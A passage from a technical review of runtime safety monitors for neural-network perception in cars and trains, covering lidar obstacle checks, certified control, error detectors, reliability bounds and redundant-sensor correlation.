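Zheng and colleagues require several checks, including correct syntax, consistent types, satisfiability and a link to a requirement. The 40-degree rule from Flight 903 could pass all of these. They also require comparison with observed behaviour, which is more promising because replaying data from earlier stalls could have shown the rule rejecting accurate readings. The NTSB had already investigated numerous upsets of large aircraft. Zheng and colleagues describe a tool, SAFE, that uses language models to turn road accident reports into simulated scenarios. Engineers could test drafted specifications against such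 scenarios before accepting them.

Both papers set out research agendas, so they do not show how often drafted specifications would be wrong. If one model does every step, it could base both the monitor and the tests on the same misreading of a requirement, and the tests would pass despite the error. Someone who understands the hazard still has to compare the formula with what the vehicle must never do.

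## Can a verified monitor guard a component that interprets images?

The proof of the train's guard assumes that the distances and speeds it uses are accurate to within a stated bound. On a car, the distance to a pedestrian may come from a neural network that interprets camera images. If the network misses the pedestrian, the error has no bound. The monitor receives no distance for that pedestrian, so it treats the road as clear and lets the car accelerate, even though its proof still holds.

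In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed four fatal collisions involving automated driving for which investigators had published reports. In each case the system failed to detect an obstacle or ignored it. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and eventually disregarded the person.

Nobody labels the images during operation, so a monitor has no correct answers to compare with the network's. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) calls this a particularly difficult challenge for monitoring. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) explains why a rule about distances doesn't carry over to a camera. A laser scanner measures distance directly but can't tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle,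 and a car that stopped for every object would be barely usable. A camera image contains the information needed to tell them apart, but no simple rule can extract it from the pixels.

### A second, simpler sensor channel

A car can avoid hitting an object without knowing what it is. Bansal and colleagues therefore reduce the monitor's task to finding how far away each obstacle is and which line on the road the car must not cross. They apply an existing geometric algorithm, Depth Clustering, to data from a lidar, which measures distance with reflected laser beams. If the algorithm detects an obstacle that the network has missed and the car could hit, the monitor brakes.

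The lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, so in each direction it records a column of points running from near to far. The algorithm calculates the slope from each point to the next, which is 0° along flat ground and 90° up a vertical surface. If the slope changes by more than 10° between neighbouring points, the algorithm treats the point as part of an obstacle.

The central proof considers two neighbouring beams that hit an upright obstacle. The slope is 0° on the ground before the obstacle, some angle α from the ground to the first hit, and 90° between the two hits. The two changes in slope, α and 90° − α, add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, well above the threshold. Any obstacle tall enough for two beams to hit is therefore certain to be detected. Bansal and colleagues extend the result to sloping ground, obstacles with a gap beneath them and small measurement errors.

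This limits the car's speed, v. If detection is certain within D metres, the car brakes at a m/s² and the computer needs L seconds, then v²/2a + vL must not exceed D. In the simulated example, the obstacle is the back of a saloon car, D is about 21 m, a is 7.5 and L is 0.01, so the limit is 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). In their tests, the lidar channel and the monitor's checks together took up to 0.048 s, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 m/s. By their rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range from 100 m to 10 m and dense fog cuts it to 1 m, which gives limits of about 12 m/s and 3.6 m/s.

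They also tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. An automatic comparison confirmed that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. They inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had detected all of them too, and that inaccurate labels had caused nearly all the mismatches. If the 7,565 cases were independent, zero misses would put the miss rate below about 1 in 2,500 with 95% confidence. But many of the cases show the same vehicle in successive frames, so the evidence is weaker than that.

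The theorem covers only stationary obstacles and only the step that separates obstacles from the ground, not the later filtering of noise. It also assumes that every beam that hits something solid returns to the sensor, which fog or a very absorbent surface can prevent. Within those limits, this is the most convincing way to guard a network against missed obstacles, because the second channel does not depend on the network. However, a lidar of this kind can't read signals or speed limits. Independent channels may also reduce the road testing needed.

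### Certified control

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that a monitor with its own perception cannot have three necessary properties at once: being simple enough to verify, intervening only when necessary, and preventing collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions. In falling snow, for example, many laser beams reflect off snowflakes. A simple monitor that brakes after a few close reflections will stop on an empty road, and one that waits for many may hit a motorcycle. Filtering out the snow would solve this but make the monitor much harder to verify.

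Their alternative, certified control, uses the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The main controller, which may include neural networks, must send a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains sensor readings that support the action and, if necessary, an interpretation of them. A small checker checks whether this evidence is sufficient. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can select which ones to include but can't forge any.

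To show that the lane ahead is clear, the controller leaves out the snowflakes and submits a grid of lidar points. The checker confirms three things:

- Every point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
- The points extend across the whole width and height of the lane.
- The gaps between neighbouring points do not exceed set limits.

Each point is physical evidence that nothing blocked the beam before it reached that point. Suppose the gaps between points are limited to 10 cm horizontally and 20 cm vertically. Any object wider and taller than this, and closer than the stopping distance, would have blocked at least one beam and produced a point that was too close. If the controller mistakes a real obstacle for snow and removes its points, it leaves a hole in the grid, and the checker rejects the certificate.

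The checker has 32 lines of code, and the controller, which contained no machine learning, has 2,162. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the code implements the check and that the check implies the safety claim. They tested it on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The checker accepted certificates when the lane was clear and rejected them when the controller had filtered out the cables. The test car did not yet sign its lidar readings. A valid certificate also doesn't rule out a tall object that is thinner than the gaps between lidar readings.

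Camera images are harder to check than lidar data because a single pixel gives no physical evidence about the road. For lane markings, the team's checker tests whether the proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. It caught several errors in recorded drives with openpilot, a driver-assistance system, but it also rejected a correct line whose paint had faded. Jackson and colleagues call this certificate "inherently less trustworthy" than the lidar certificate.

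### The Düsseldorf railway study

*Certified control for train sign classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2025) applies the idea to three similar-looking signs in a German shunting yard. One means stop, and the other two mean that a train may pass. Each sign contains two roughly semicircular shapes, and the signs differ only in the angle of these shapes, which is 0°, 45° or 90°.

A YOLOv8 network finds the signs. Its certificate consists of the image, the name of the sign and a box showing where it is. The checker crops the image to the box, converts it to greyscale and traces the outlines in it with standard image-processing routines. It accepts the sign only if it finds two separate outlines of suitable size whose areas and angles match to within 20%, and whose angle is within 18° of the expected one. The check takes about 0.7 ms, compared with 2 to 8 ms for the network.

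There were few suitable railway photographs, so the researchers pasted 74,935 signs onto 45,472 frames filmed from trains. They blurred, darkened and pixelated many of them to provoke mistakes. They tested three sizes of network.

| Network | Wrong detections, before and after checking | Correct detections, before and after checking | Correct detections rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 17,440 → 1 | 40,563 → 32,902 | 19% |
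| Small | 3,044 → 1 | 49,052 → 39,843 | 19% |
| Medium | 10,135 → 0 | 41,598 → 37,793 | 9% |

The checker removed almost every wrong detection, but it also rejected some real signs. Because of these rejections and the signs that the network missed, the system found and confirmed only 44% to 53% of all signs. These figures come from deliberately difficult artificial images, so they don't predict how the system would perform on a real train.

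Losing a correct detection can also be dangerous. If the detection of a sign that lets the train pass is lost, the train stops unnecessarily, but if the detection of a stop sign is lost, the train may run past the sign. The checker can't help with a sign the network never reported. Roßbach and Leuschel suggest using a map of where signs stand, so that the train can treat a missing sign as a stop sign.

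The checker has not yet been formally verified. A proof would show that it accepts exactly the images that meet its conditions, provided that the routines for tracing outlines are correct, but not that every such image contains the sign. One of the two wrong detections the checker accepted met all the conditions, though a stricter limit on the angle would have excluded it. For the lidar certificate, geometry connects the check to the absence of an obstacle, so that connection can be proved too. For the signs, how reliably passing the check means that the sign is present can only be measured, and the result holds only for images like those in the test.

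### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Most research on monitoring perception has tried instead to recognise when a network is likely to be wrong. Many of these methods look for inputs that differ from the training data, such as a dog when the training images contained no dogs, an overturned lorry or a foggy street. Ferreira and colleagues describe several kinds:

- The network's own confidence scores are the simplest signal. They add up to 1 like probabilities, but they are often high for wrong answers.
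- Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with some of its units randomly switched off. If the answers vary widely, the network is uncertain.
- An autoencoder is a second network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unfamiliar.
- Other detectors compare the activity inside the network with the activity recorded during training.

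A network may classify an unfamiliar image correctly, and it also makes mistakes on familiar ones. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote their survey, the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, mislabelled about 9% of the test images. They found that published results conflicted, and that methods with provably accurate estimates of uncertainty were too slow for real-time use.

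*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) compared two simple detectors on small photographs, some with altered brightness. Its figures imply that the detector based on an autoencoder caught 57% of the classifier's errors but also rejected 45% of its correct answers. The detector based on the classifier's internal activity caught 23% of the errors and rejected 23% of the correct answers, so it did no better than rejecting images at random. Both were built as demonstrations, and better detectors exist.

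Vardal and colleagues trained a monitor to estimate risk directly. They took 4,110 pictures of speed-limit signs and added five levels of haze and five of blur in every combination, which gave 25 sets of images. They then measured a sign classifier's accuracy on each set. They labelled sets with accuracy above 70% as safe for normal driving, sets below 40% as a reason to stop, and sets in between as a reason to slow down. The monitor, a second network, learned to predict the label from a single image and was right 92% of the time, compared with 60% for always answering "normal".

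That is a useful warning of bad visibility, but it gives little protection against a particular misread sign. The classifier may be wrong about almost 30% of the signs in a set labelled "normal". The monitor was also tested on the same kinds of haze and blur it was trained on.

Bensalem and colleagues doubt that learned models can be free of faults, and their doubts also apply to a monitor that is itself a neural network. Engineers can prove that the monitor's code correctly compares a score with a threshold, but they can't prove that the score is high whenever the monitored network is wrong. Such a monitor can still be useful as an additional warning, if engineers measure its error rates in the operating domain, the conditions for which they designed the system.

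### Rules about consistency over time

Pedestrians don't vanish from one frame to the next, so a network that detects one in some frames but not in others has probably made a mistake. A monitor can check for this without knowing what is on the road. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents FAME, a framework that turns such rules into monitoring code to catch silent failures, which are wrong answers given with no sign of error.

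One study tested a single rule with one network, YOLOv4, in a driving simulator. Under the rule, if the network classifies an object within 30 m ahead as a pedestrian, it must detect that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while the object stays in that area. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In another 100, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the rule in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of these (93.5%). In one case, low sun blinded the camera and a pedestrian disappeared from the network's output for 12 frames.

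With only 31 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang counted failures as breaches of the rule that the monitor checks, so the 93.5% is the share of rule breaches it caught, not the share of dangerous mistakes or accidents. The monitor only observed, so the test doesn't show whether a car could have stopped in time. Yang and Wang give no false-alarm rate for the difficult scenarios, where false alarms are most likely.

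In both misses, the network confidently classified the pedestrian as some other object, such as a statue. A consistency rule can't catch a mistake that the network makes consistently, including never detecting a pedestrian. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian a statue. A monitor could check this in a simulator, but on the road, checking it would require already knowing that the object was a pedestrian.

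Even if the 93.5% held on real roads, undetected failures would be only about fifteen times rarer. A network that failed once in 1,000 hours would still have an undetected failure about once in 15,500 hours. Yang and Wang suggest that the monitor could help a car meet the strictest automotive safety level, but that claim needs much stronger evidence than this experiment provides. They generated the monitor's code automatically and tested it by comparing its output with a separate evaluation, but they did not prove it correct.

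### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Proofs about a checker don't show how much safer it makes the vehicle, so engineers have to measure that separately. Guerin and colleagues define three measures for this. Each trip, or each image in a simpler test, gets one score for safety and one for progress with the mission. The measures are averages over all the trips:

- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
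- Residual hazard is the safety score with perfect perception minus the score with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the mission score without the monitor minus the score with it.

Suppose a car makes 1,000 trips. Each trip gets a safety score of 1 if there is no accident and a mission score of 1 if the car arrives. Either score is otherwise 0. Without a monitor, 20 trips end in an accident and 980 succeed. With perfect perception, there would be no accidents. A monitor stops the car on 15 of the 20 dangerous trips, but also on 100 that would have succeeded.

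The safety gain is 15/1,000 = 0.015, the residual hazard is 5/1,000 = 0.005 and the availability cost is 100/1,000 = 0.1. The first two always add up to the hazard without the monitor, here 0.02. If another car rear-ends this one in 2 of the 100 unnecessary stops, the safety gain falls to 0.013 and the residual hazard rises to 0.007. The monitor's detection rate would still be 15 out of 20, because it doesn't account for harm caused by unnecessary stops.

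The results depend heavily on what the scores measure. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with automatic emergency braking and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with various image faults. The monitor stopped the car if the contrast was too low or if objects appeared too suddenly to be plausible.

| Scored on | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
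|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the network | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first method, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors with little loss. By the second, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. The loss was so much greater because a single alarm ended the run. A monitor with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm in each frame would stop 89% of harmless runs within 220 frames, the length of these simulations. The accident figures rest on only about eight crashes, four of them prevented, but the effect of repeated false alarms does not depend on that small sample.

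In another of their tests, a drone in trouble had to choose a landing site from an aerial image, and a monitor rejected sites that looked unsafe. The monitor rejected about 80% of the unsafe sites but reduced the hazard of the final landings by only about a third. Sometimes it also rejected the only good site, and the drone then had to open its parachute wherever it was.

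## How much testing can a verified monitor save?

A monitor saves testing if an assessor can multiply two modest figures, one for the component and one for the monitor, instead of demonstrating one extreme figure for the whole vehicle. Littlewood and Rushby worked out when this multiplication is valid. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was that the system fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers might have claimed that it had no design faults.

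### Why two failure rates do not simply multiply

Suppose two complex channels each fail on one demand in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on one demand in a million. Experiments with separately developed programs have shown that assuming independence is unsafe, because some demands are harder than others. If 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 10% of those and on no others, each still fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. But both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate if failures were independent.

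Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by treating the simpler channel as "possibly perfect", meaning that it may have no fault that could ever cause a critical failure. Its probability of imperfection is the assessor's degree of belief that it has at least one such fault. A hard demand can make a faulty program more likely to fail, but it doesn't affect whether the program has a fault.

For a monitored component, the argument runs as follows:

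1. In any short period, a dangerous failure of the whole system requires the component to fail and the monitor to miss it.
2. A perfect monitor misses nothing, so a monitor that misses a failure must be imperfect. The chance that the component fails and the monitor misses it is therefore no greater than the chance that the component fails and the monitor is imperfect.
3. A fault in the monitor reveals nothing about whether the component will fail in the next hour. If both figures are known, the second chance in step 2 is simply their product.

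The system's dangerous failure rate is therefore at most the component's failure rate, F_A, times the monitor's probability of imperfection, P_B1. Step 2 pessimistically assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every failure, so the bound doesn't depend on which failures a faulty monitor would catch.

Some events defeat the component and the monitor together, such as the failure of a sensor that both use. Littlewood and Rushby add a rate M1 for these common-cause failures, which gives

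dangerous failure rate ≤ M1 + F_A × P_B1.

The bound covers detection only. If the fallback controller fails on one call in 100, it adds another F_A × 0.01, however good the monitor is.

### Which values are credible?

In practice, an assessor has only beliefs about F_A and P_B1, and these beliefs may be linked. Someone who sees the component fail in testing may suspect that the designers misunderstood the requirements, and may then also trust the monitor less. For two-channel systems like the one at Sizewell, Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into one term, C, the probability that both channels are certain to fail. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, in line with the limits that British assessors place on such claims. With a failure probability of 10⁻³ for the complex channel and a probability of imperfection of 10⁻² for the simple one, the system fails on at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵ of demands,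 and half of that bound comes from C.

They consider M1 less of an obstacle for monitored systems. The component follows detailed requirements while the monitor checks a property from the safety case, so an assessor's beliefs about the two should be easier to separate. This view is optimistic if one team writes both the requirements and the property after the same hazard analysis. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the analysis missed a hazard that causes an accident every 100,000 hours. That chance alone adds 10⁻⁷ per hour to the expected failure rate.

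Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P_B1 between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, depending on how much of the monitor the proofs cover. One way to interpret 10⁻² is that, of all the monitors similar teams might have built for the same task with the same methods, one in a hundred has a dangerous fault. Nobody has such a collection to count. They acknowledge that there is no experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection, so they chose a cautious value for their example.

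Aircraft software provides some indirect evidence. In *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby estimates from past incidents that its actual failure rate may be around 10⁻⁷. This would fit a probability of imperfection of 10⁻⁴ and a failure rate of 10⁻³ for faulty software. But the development process might instead produce a much lower probability of imperfection, and Rushby does not know which explanation is right.

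Testing adds little to the belief that the monitor is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, point out that a long run without failures is consistent with both a perfect program and one that fails extremely rarely. They therefore use a weaker claim, "quasi-perfection", which means a failure probability below a very small threshold, such as one in a million demands. In one illustration, the assessor starts at least 90% sure that the program is perfect. After 100,000 demands without a failure, the chance that it is not even quasi-perfect could still be 2.5%. If the assessor starts only 22% sure, that chance could be 74%. Most of the confidence therefore has to come from proof and simplicity. If the monitor fails during testing, the assessor must abandon the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the monitor entirely.

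### Multiply the claims and add the doubts

Assessors can also combine their figures without assuming that their beliefs about the component and the monitor are unrelated. Littlewood and Rushby describe a rule by Littlewood and Povyakalo for doing so: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that the component fails on fewer than 10⁻⁴ of demands, and 90% confident that the monitor's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, the doubts are 5% and 10%. The chance that either claim is wrong is then at most 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that both hold and that the system fails on fewer than 10⁻⁸ of demands.

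This is a statement about confidence and does not limit the expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues describe an assessor who is 95% confident that the complex channel's failure probability is below 10⁻⁵, and 95% confident that the simple channel has less than a 10⁻² chance of not being quasi-perfect. The system's expected failure probability could still be about 0.05, because there may be a 5% chance that both claims are wrong, and the assessor has set no upper limit on either probability in that case. If the assessor is also certain that the two probabilities are at most 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ respectively, the bound falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Ruling out the worst cases can therefore lower the bound more than improving the main estimates.

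### A target of 10⁻⁸ per hour

If a vehicle may have at most one dangerous failure in 10⁸ hours, demonstrating this directly at 95% confidence takes 300 million failure-free hours. With P_B1 = 10⁻² and no common causes of failure, testing has to demonstrate a component failure rate of only 10⁻⁶ per hour, which takes 3 million hours. A thousand vehicles running continuously would need about four months instead of 34 years. For 95% confidence in the product of the component's failure rate and P_B1 as well, 2.5% doubt could be allowed for each, which raises the component testing to about 3.7 million hours.

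Common causes reduce the saving because they lower the component's maximum allowed failure rate to (10⁻⁸ − M1)/P_B1. The table shows how many failure-free hours the component then needs.

| M1, per hour | P_B1 = 10⁻² | P_B1 = 10⁻³ | P_B1 = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 million | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 million | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 30 million | 3 million | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Target missed | Target missed | Target missed |

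In the last row, common causes alone produce ten times the permitted failures. Neither a flawless proof of the monitor nor a component that never failed by itself would prevent these failures. A shared sensor that gives dangerously wrong readings once in ten million hours is enough to cause this failure rate.

Road testing cannot show that M1 is small enough either. Demonstrating a rate below 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 600 million hours, twice as long as testing the whole vehicle directly. The evidence has to come from design features, such as separate sensors and power supplies, and from failure records for standard parts that have run for far longer in other machines.

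The component's test must also count every occasion on which the monitor had to prevent an accident as a failure of the component, even though nobody was hurt. A network that fails this way once in 10,000 hours has a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, so it meets the target only if P_B1 is 10⁻⁴ or less and M1 is negligible. Such failures are much more common than accidents, so a test fleet can measure their rate reasonably quickly.

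### The cost of false alarms

A monitor also introduces a risk of its own, because it can intervene when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby combine both risks in one formula:

risk per hour ≤ c1 × (M1 + F_A × P_B1) + c2 × (M2 + F_B2 × P_B2).

Here c1 is the cost of a missed failure and c2 is the cost of a false alarm. P_B2 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that causes false alarms, F_B2 is the rate of false alarms if it does, and M2 is the rate of false alarms from shared causes.

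Suppose one unnecessary emergency stop in 1,000 causes an accident as bad as those the monitor is meant to prevent. A monitor that stops the car unnecessarily once in 1,000 hours then causes one such accident in a million hours, a hundred times the target rate. To keep the accidents it causes within a tenth of the target rate, the monitor must stop the car unnecessarily no more than once in a million hours.

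A low rate of missed failures is comparatively easy to reach, because F_A is already small and P_B1 only has to reduce it further. The false-alarm term does not start out small in this way. Littlewood and Rushby estimate that a monitor whose false alarms do serious harm would need a P_B2 of about 10⁻⁶. Failure-free tests that show F_B2 to be about 10⁻³ would relax the required P_B2 to about 10⁻³ as well. A false alarm would have done little harm in the A340's fuel system but was dangerous on Flight 903.

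Proving a guard correct does not eliminate interventions that turn out to be unnecessary. The train's guard blocks acceleration whenever a full second of it could lead to an overrun, even when the network would have braked after half a second. The rule is correct, so even a perfect monitor intervenes in these cases. Designers have to measure how often this happens with the actual network and make each intervention as gentle as possible.

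### When a better network makes the vehicle less safe

A monitor's coverage is the share of the component's dangerous situations that the monitor detects and averts. It depends on which dangerous situations the component causes, and retraining changes them. Engineers often propose a simpler calculation based on coverage. If the component causes one dangerous situation in 10,000 hours and the monitor has 99% coverage, the vehicle should have one accident in a million hours. Terrosi and colleagues call this solution "illusory" because coverage depends on the component.

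The experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator, and a single neural network that drove a car from camera images. Five versions of the network, saved at different stages of training, each drove in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The monitor was conventional software that had not been formally verified. It used lidar to track objects ahead and braked when the car came too close to one.

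The researchers first ran each trip without the monitor. If the trip ended in a crash, they replayed the same actions and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds. The monitor could therefore prevent crashes but never cause any. The table compares the second and fifth versions of the network, the two that crashed least without the monitor.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, network alone | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
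|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Training made the network on its own safer in every row of the table, but it made the monitored car more dangerous. With twice as many vehicles, the later network crashed 26% less than the earlier one without the monitor but 18% more with it. The later network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor handled well, and more of the remaining ones were situations the monitor could not handle. An assessor who measured coverage with the earlier network and assumed that it stayed the same would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the later network with the monitor, averaged over all traffic levels.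 The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction was 39% too low.

A car that crashes every two or three kilometres is unlike any on the road, and Terrosi and colleagues claim only that a safety case may not rest on the assumption that the effect is absent, not that it is common in real vehicles. They call for a new assessment of the whole system whenever the network changes. With twice the vehicles and the fifth network, the monitor also raised false alerts in 0.8% of simulation steps. At ten steps a second, that is nearly five a minute, though many probably belonged to the same episode. A real car would have to suppress most of them, and coverage might then fall further.

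### Does this objection reach a proved monitor?

The lidar monitor missed at least a quarter of the crashes in most of these tests, so it was certainly imperfect. P_B1 in Littlewood and Rushby's bound is therefore 1, and the monitor doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. The bound allows a reduction based only on the probability that the monitor misses nothing, which doesn't depend on which dangerous situations the network gets into most often.

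The proof of the train's guard supports such a claim because it applies to every possible driver. As long as its assumptions hold and the code is right, the monitor's coverage is 100% for both the old network and the retrained one. If the proof or the code is wrong, the bound already assumes that the monitor misses everything. Retraining therefore leaves P_B1 unchanged.

Each new version of the network does change F_A, so the component's own test has to start again. With P_B1 = 10⁻², each version needs another 3 million hours of testing, which is hardly practical for a network that changes every month. With P_B1 = 10⁻⁴, it needs 30,000 hours, or 30 hours on each of a thousand vehicles. For learned components, a stronger proof therefore saves testing with every new version as well as at the first certification.

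The objection does apply where the monitor's assumptions fail. Suppose the rails are slippery on one approach in a million, so that the train brakes at 0.8 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², and that the train makes ten approaches an hour. The network usually brakes 200 m earlier than the guard requires, so the train still stops in time. Its developers then retrain it for punctuality, and it learns to brake as late as the guard allows. The train now passes the end of its authority on slippery rails. The monitor never had to intervene in dry tests of either version, so F_A looks the same, but M1 has risen from almost nothing to 10⁻⁵ per hour.

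A developer who wants to keep an old value of M1 after retraining has to calculate it for the worst driver, one that relies fully on every assumption. In this example, the result is 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the target. The alternatives are to prove the guard for weaker brakes, keep the train off slippery rails, or measure how each new network behaves near the limit. Measuring each network is part of the whole-system assessment that Terrosi and colleagues recommend, but the developer can concentrate on the conditions in which an assumption might fail.

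### Mobileye's argument for testing only the sensors

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has proposed a similar division for cars. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from a rate of about one death per million hours of human driving and argue that the public will accept machines only if they are a thousand times safer. Showing this by driving would take on the order of a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and the driving would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. Simulation does not solve the problem, because other road users react to the car, and a simulator that is accurate for one planner may not capture how human drivers react when another planner confuses them with an odd manoeuvre.

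They propose to prove the planning safe instead, using a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules formalise common-sense duties, such as keeping a safe distance, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where the view is blocked. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + Aρ²/2 + (v_r + Aρ)²/2B − v_f²/2B_f,

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, A is the most it may accelerate during that time, B is the least it will then brake, and B_f is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake. Apart from the last term, this is the guard for the train, with ρ in place of the control cycle.

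When the gap falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at B or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is by induction over time. A collision can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe, and the required response from that moment prevents it. The car can check every other road user separately and obey the strictest limit, so the rules never require it to brake and accelerate at once. Like the train's theorem, the proof holds for any planner that follows the rules.

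The safe distance depends heavily on the assumptions made about other cars. If both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, A = 2 m/s², B = 4 m/s² and B_f = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 58 m. It rises to 66 m if the front car might brake at 10 m/s², and to 97 m if that car might stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because cautious values would block traffic, while less cautious ones would leave more accidents that the proof doesn't cover.

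The RSS proof also falls short of the original target, which is a rate of deaths. It shows only that the car does not cause accidents, given reasonable assumptions about others, because a car hemmed in on all sides cannot prevent the cars around it from hitting it. People also die in accidents that others cause, so someone still has to estimate how often other drivers break the assumptions.

Once planning has been proved, developers still need to test sensing. They can do this on recorded data because the test does not require other drivers to react to the car. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) emphasises that only errors that could make the car break the rules matter for safety. Mistaking a lorry for a bus usually does no harm, but placing it 30 m too far away may cause a crash. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022)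 adds that developers can collect the data before the rest of the car exists and reuse it when other components change. The brakes and steering still need tests on a moving vehicle, but these tests no longer depend on the planner.

The reuse has a limit similar to the one in the lidar monitor experiment. A new planner may follow other cars more closely or change lanes more often, so the sensors capture scenes that differ from the recordings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest altering recorded data to create the missing views. This would require separate evidence that the altered data is realistic.

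### Are redundant sensors independent?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that having at least two independent subsystems detect every object reduces the sensing data needed to about 10⁵ hours, a ten-thousandth of the direct requirement. If their errors are truly independent, two subsystems that each make a dangerous error in about one hour in 32,000 would both do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Showing the error rate of either one takes about 95,000 hours of data.

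*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test...* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) calculates how often two subsystems fail together when their failures are not fully independent. If each subsystem fails with a small probability p and their failures have correlation r, both fail with probability of about r × p + p². Since p is tiny, the first term dominates even when r is small. The table applies this formula to Mobileye's target, again treating each hour as one trial.

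| Correlation between errors | Error rate each subsystem must show, per hour | Failure-free hours for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 95,000 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| 0.25 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 750 million |
| 0.6 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 billion |

A correlation of 0.01 multiplies the testing required by more than 300, although it would be negligible for most other purposes. Developers also cannot easily show that the correlation is low enough. Gottschalk and colleagues found that doing so takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly, which removes the reason for splitting the system.

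They also measured correlations between networks that classified handwritten letters and small photographs. Networks trained on the same data had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Using separate training data, different architectures and different starting weights reduced the correlation only to about 0.6. A special training method lowered the correlation for letters to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to roughly 72%. Giving each network its own view of a three-dimensional digit worked better, with correlations of about 0.25.

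These were toy problems, and the networks were wrong far more often than a car's sensors could be. A camera, a radar and a lidar also differ much more than five views of the same digit, so the real correlation may be lower. But the developer has to provide evidence for that, and there are reasons to expect some correlation. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), experiments show that sensor performance depends strongly on the traffic scenario. The scenario therefore acts as a common cause, which is the problem of hard demands again. For this reason, the framework estimates performance separately for each scenario and uses test tracks for rare, dangerous ones. According to the paper, data from an existing fleet is also not enough to predict how new sensors will perform.

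*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) still predicts that separate targets for each channel will save effort, provided that developers analyse the dependence and include it in their statistics. One of its two models, the beta-binomial, accounts for dependence between sensor errors. This is sounder than assuming independence, but the saving then depends on how well the model describes events too rare to appear in the data.

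If one channel might be perfect, an assessor can avoid measuring how the two channels' errors are correlated. For stationary obstacles, the lidar check that Bansal and colleagues proved is a candidate. If the proof also covered the rest of the lidar channel, the assessor could multiply the rate at which the camera network misses such obstacles by the chance that the lidar channel has a fault. Fog would still count towards M1, because it weakens both the lidar's beams and the camera's image.

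## What credit does IEC 61508 give to a verified monitor?

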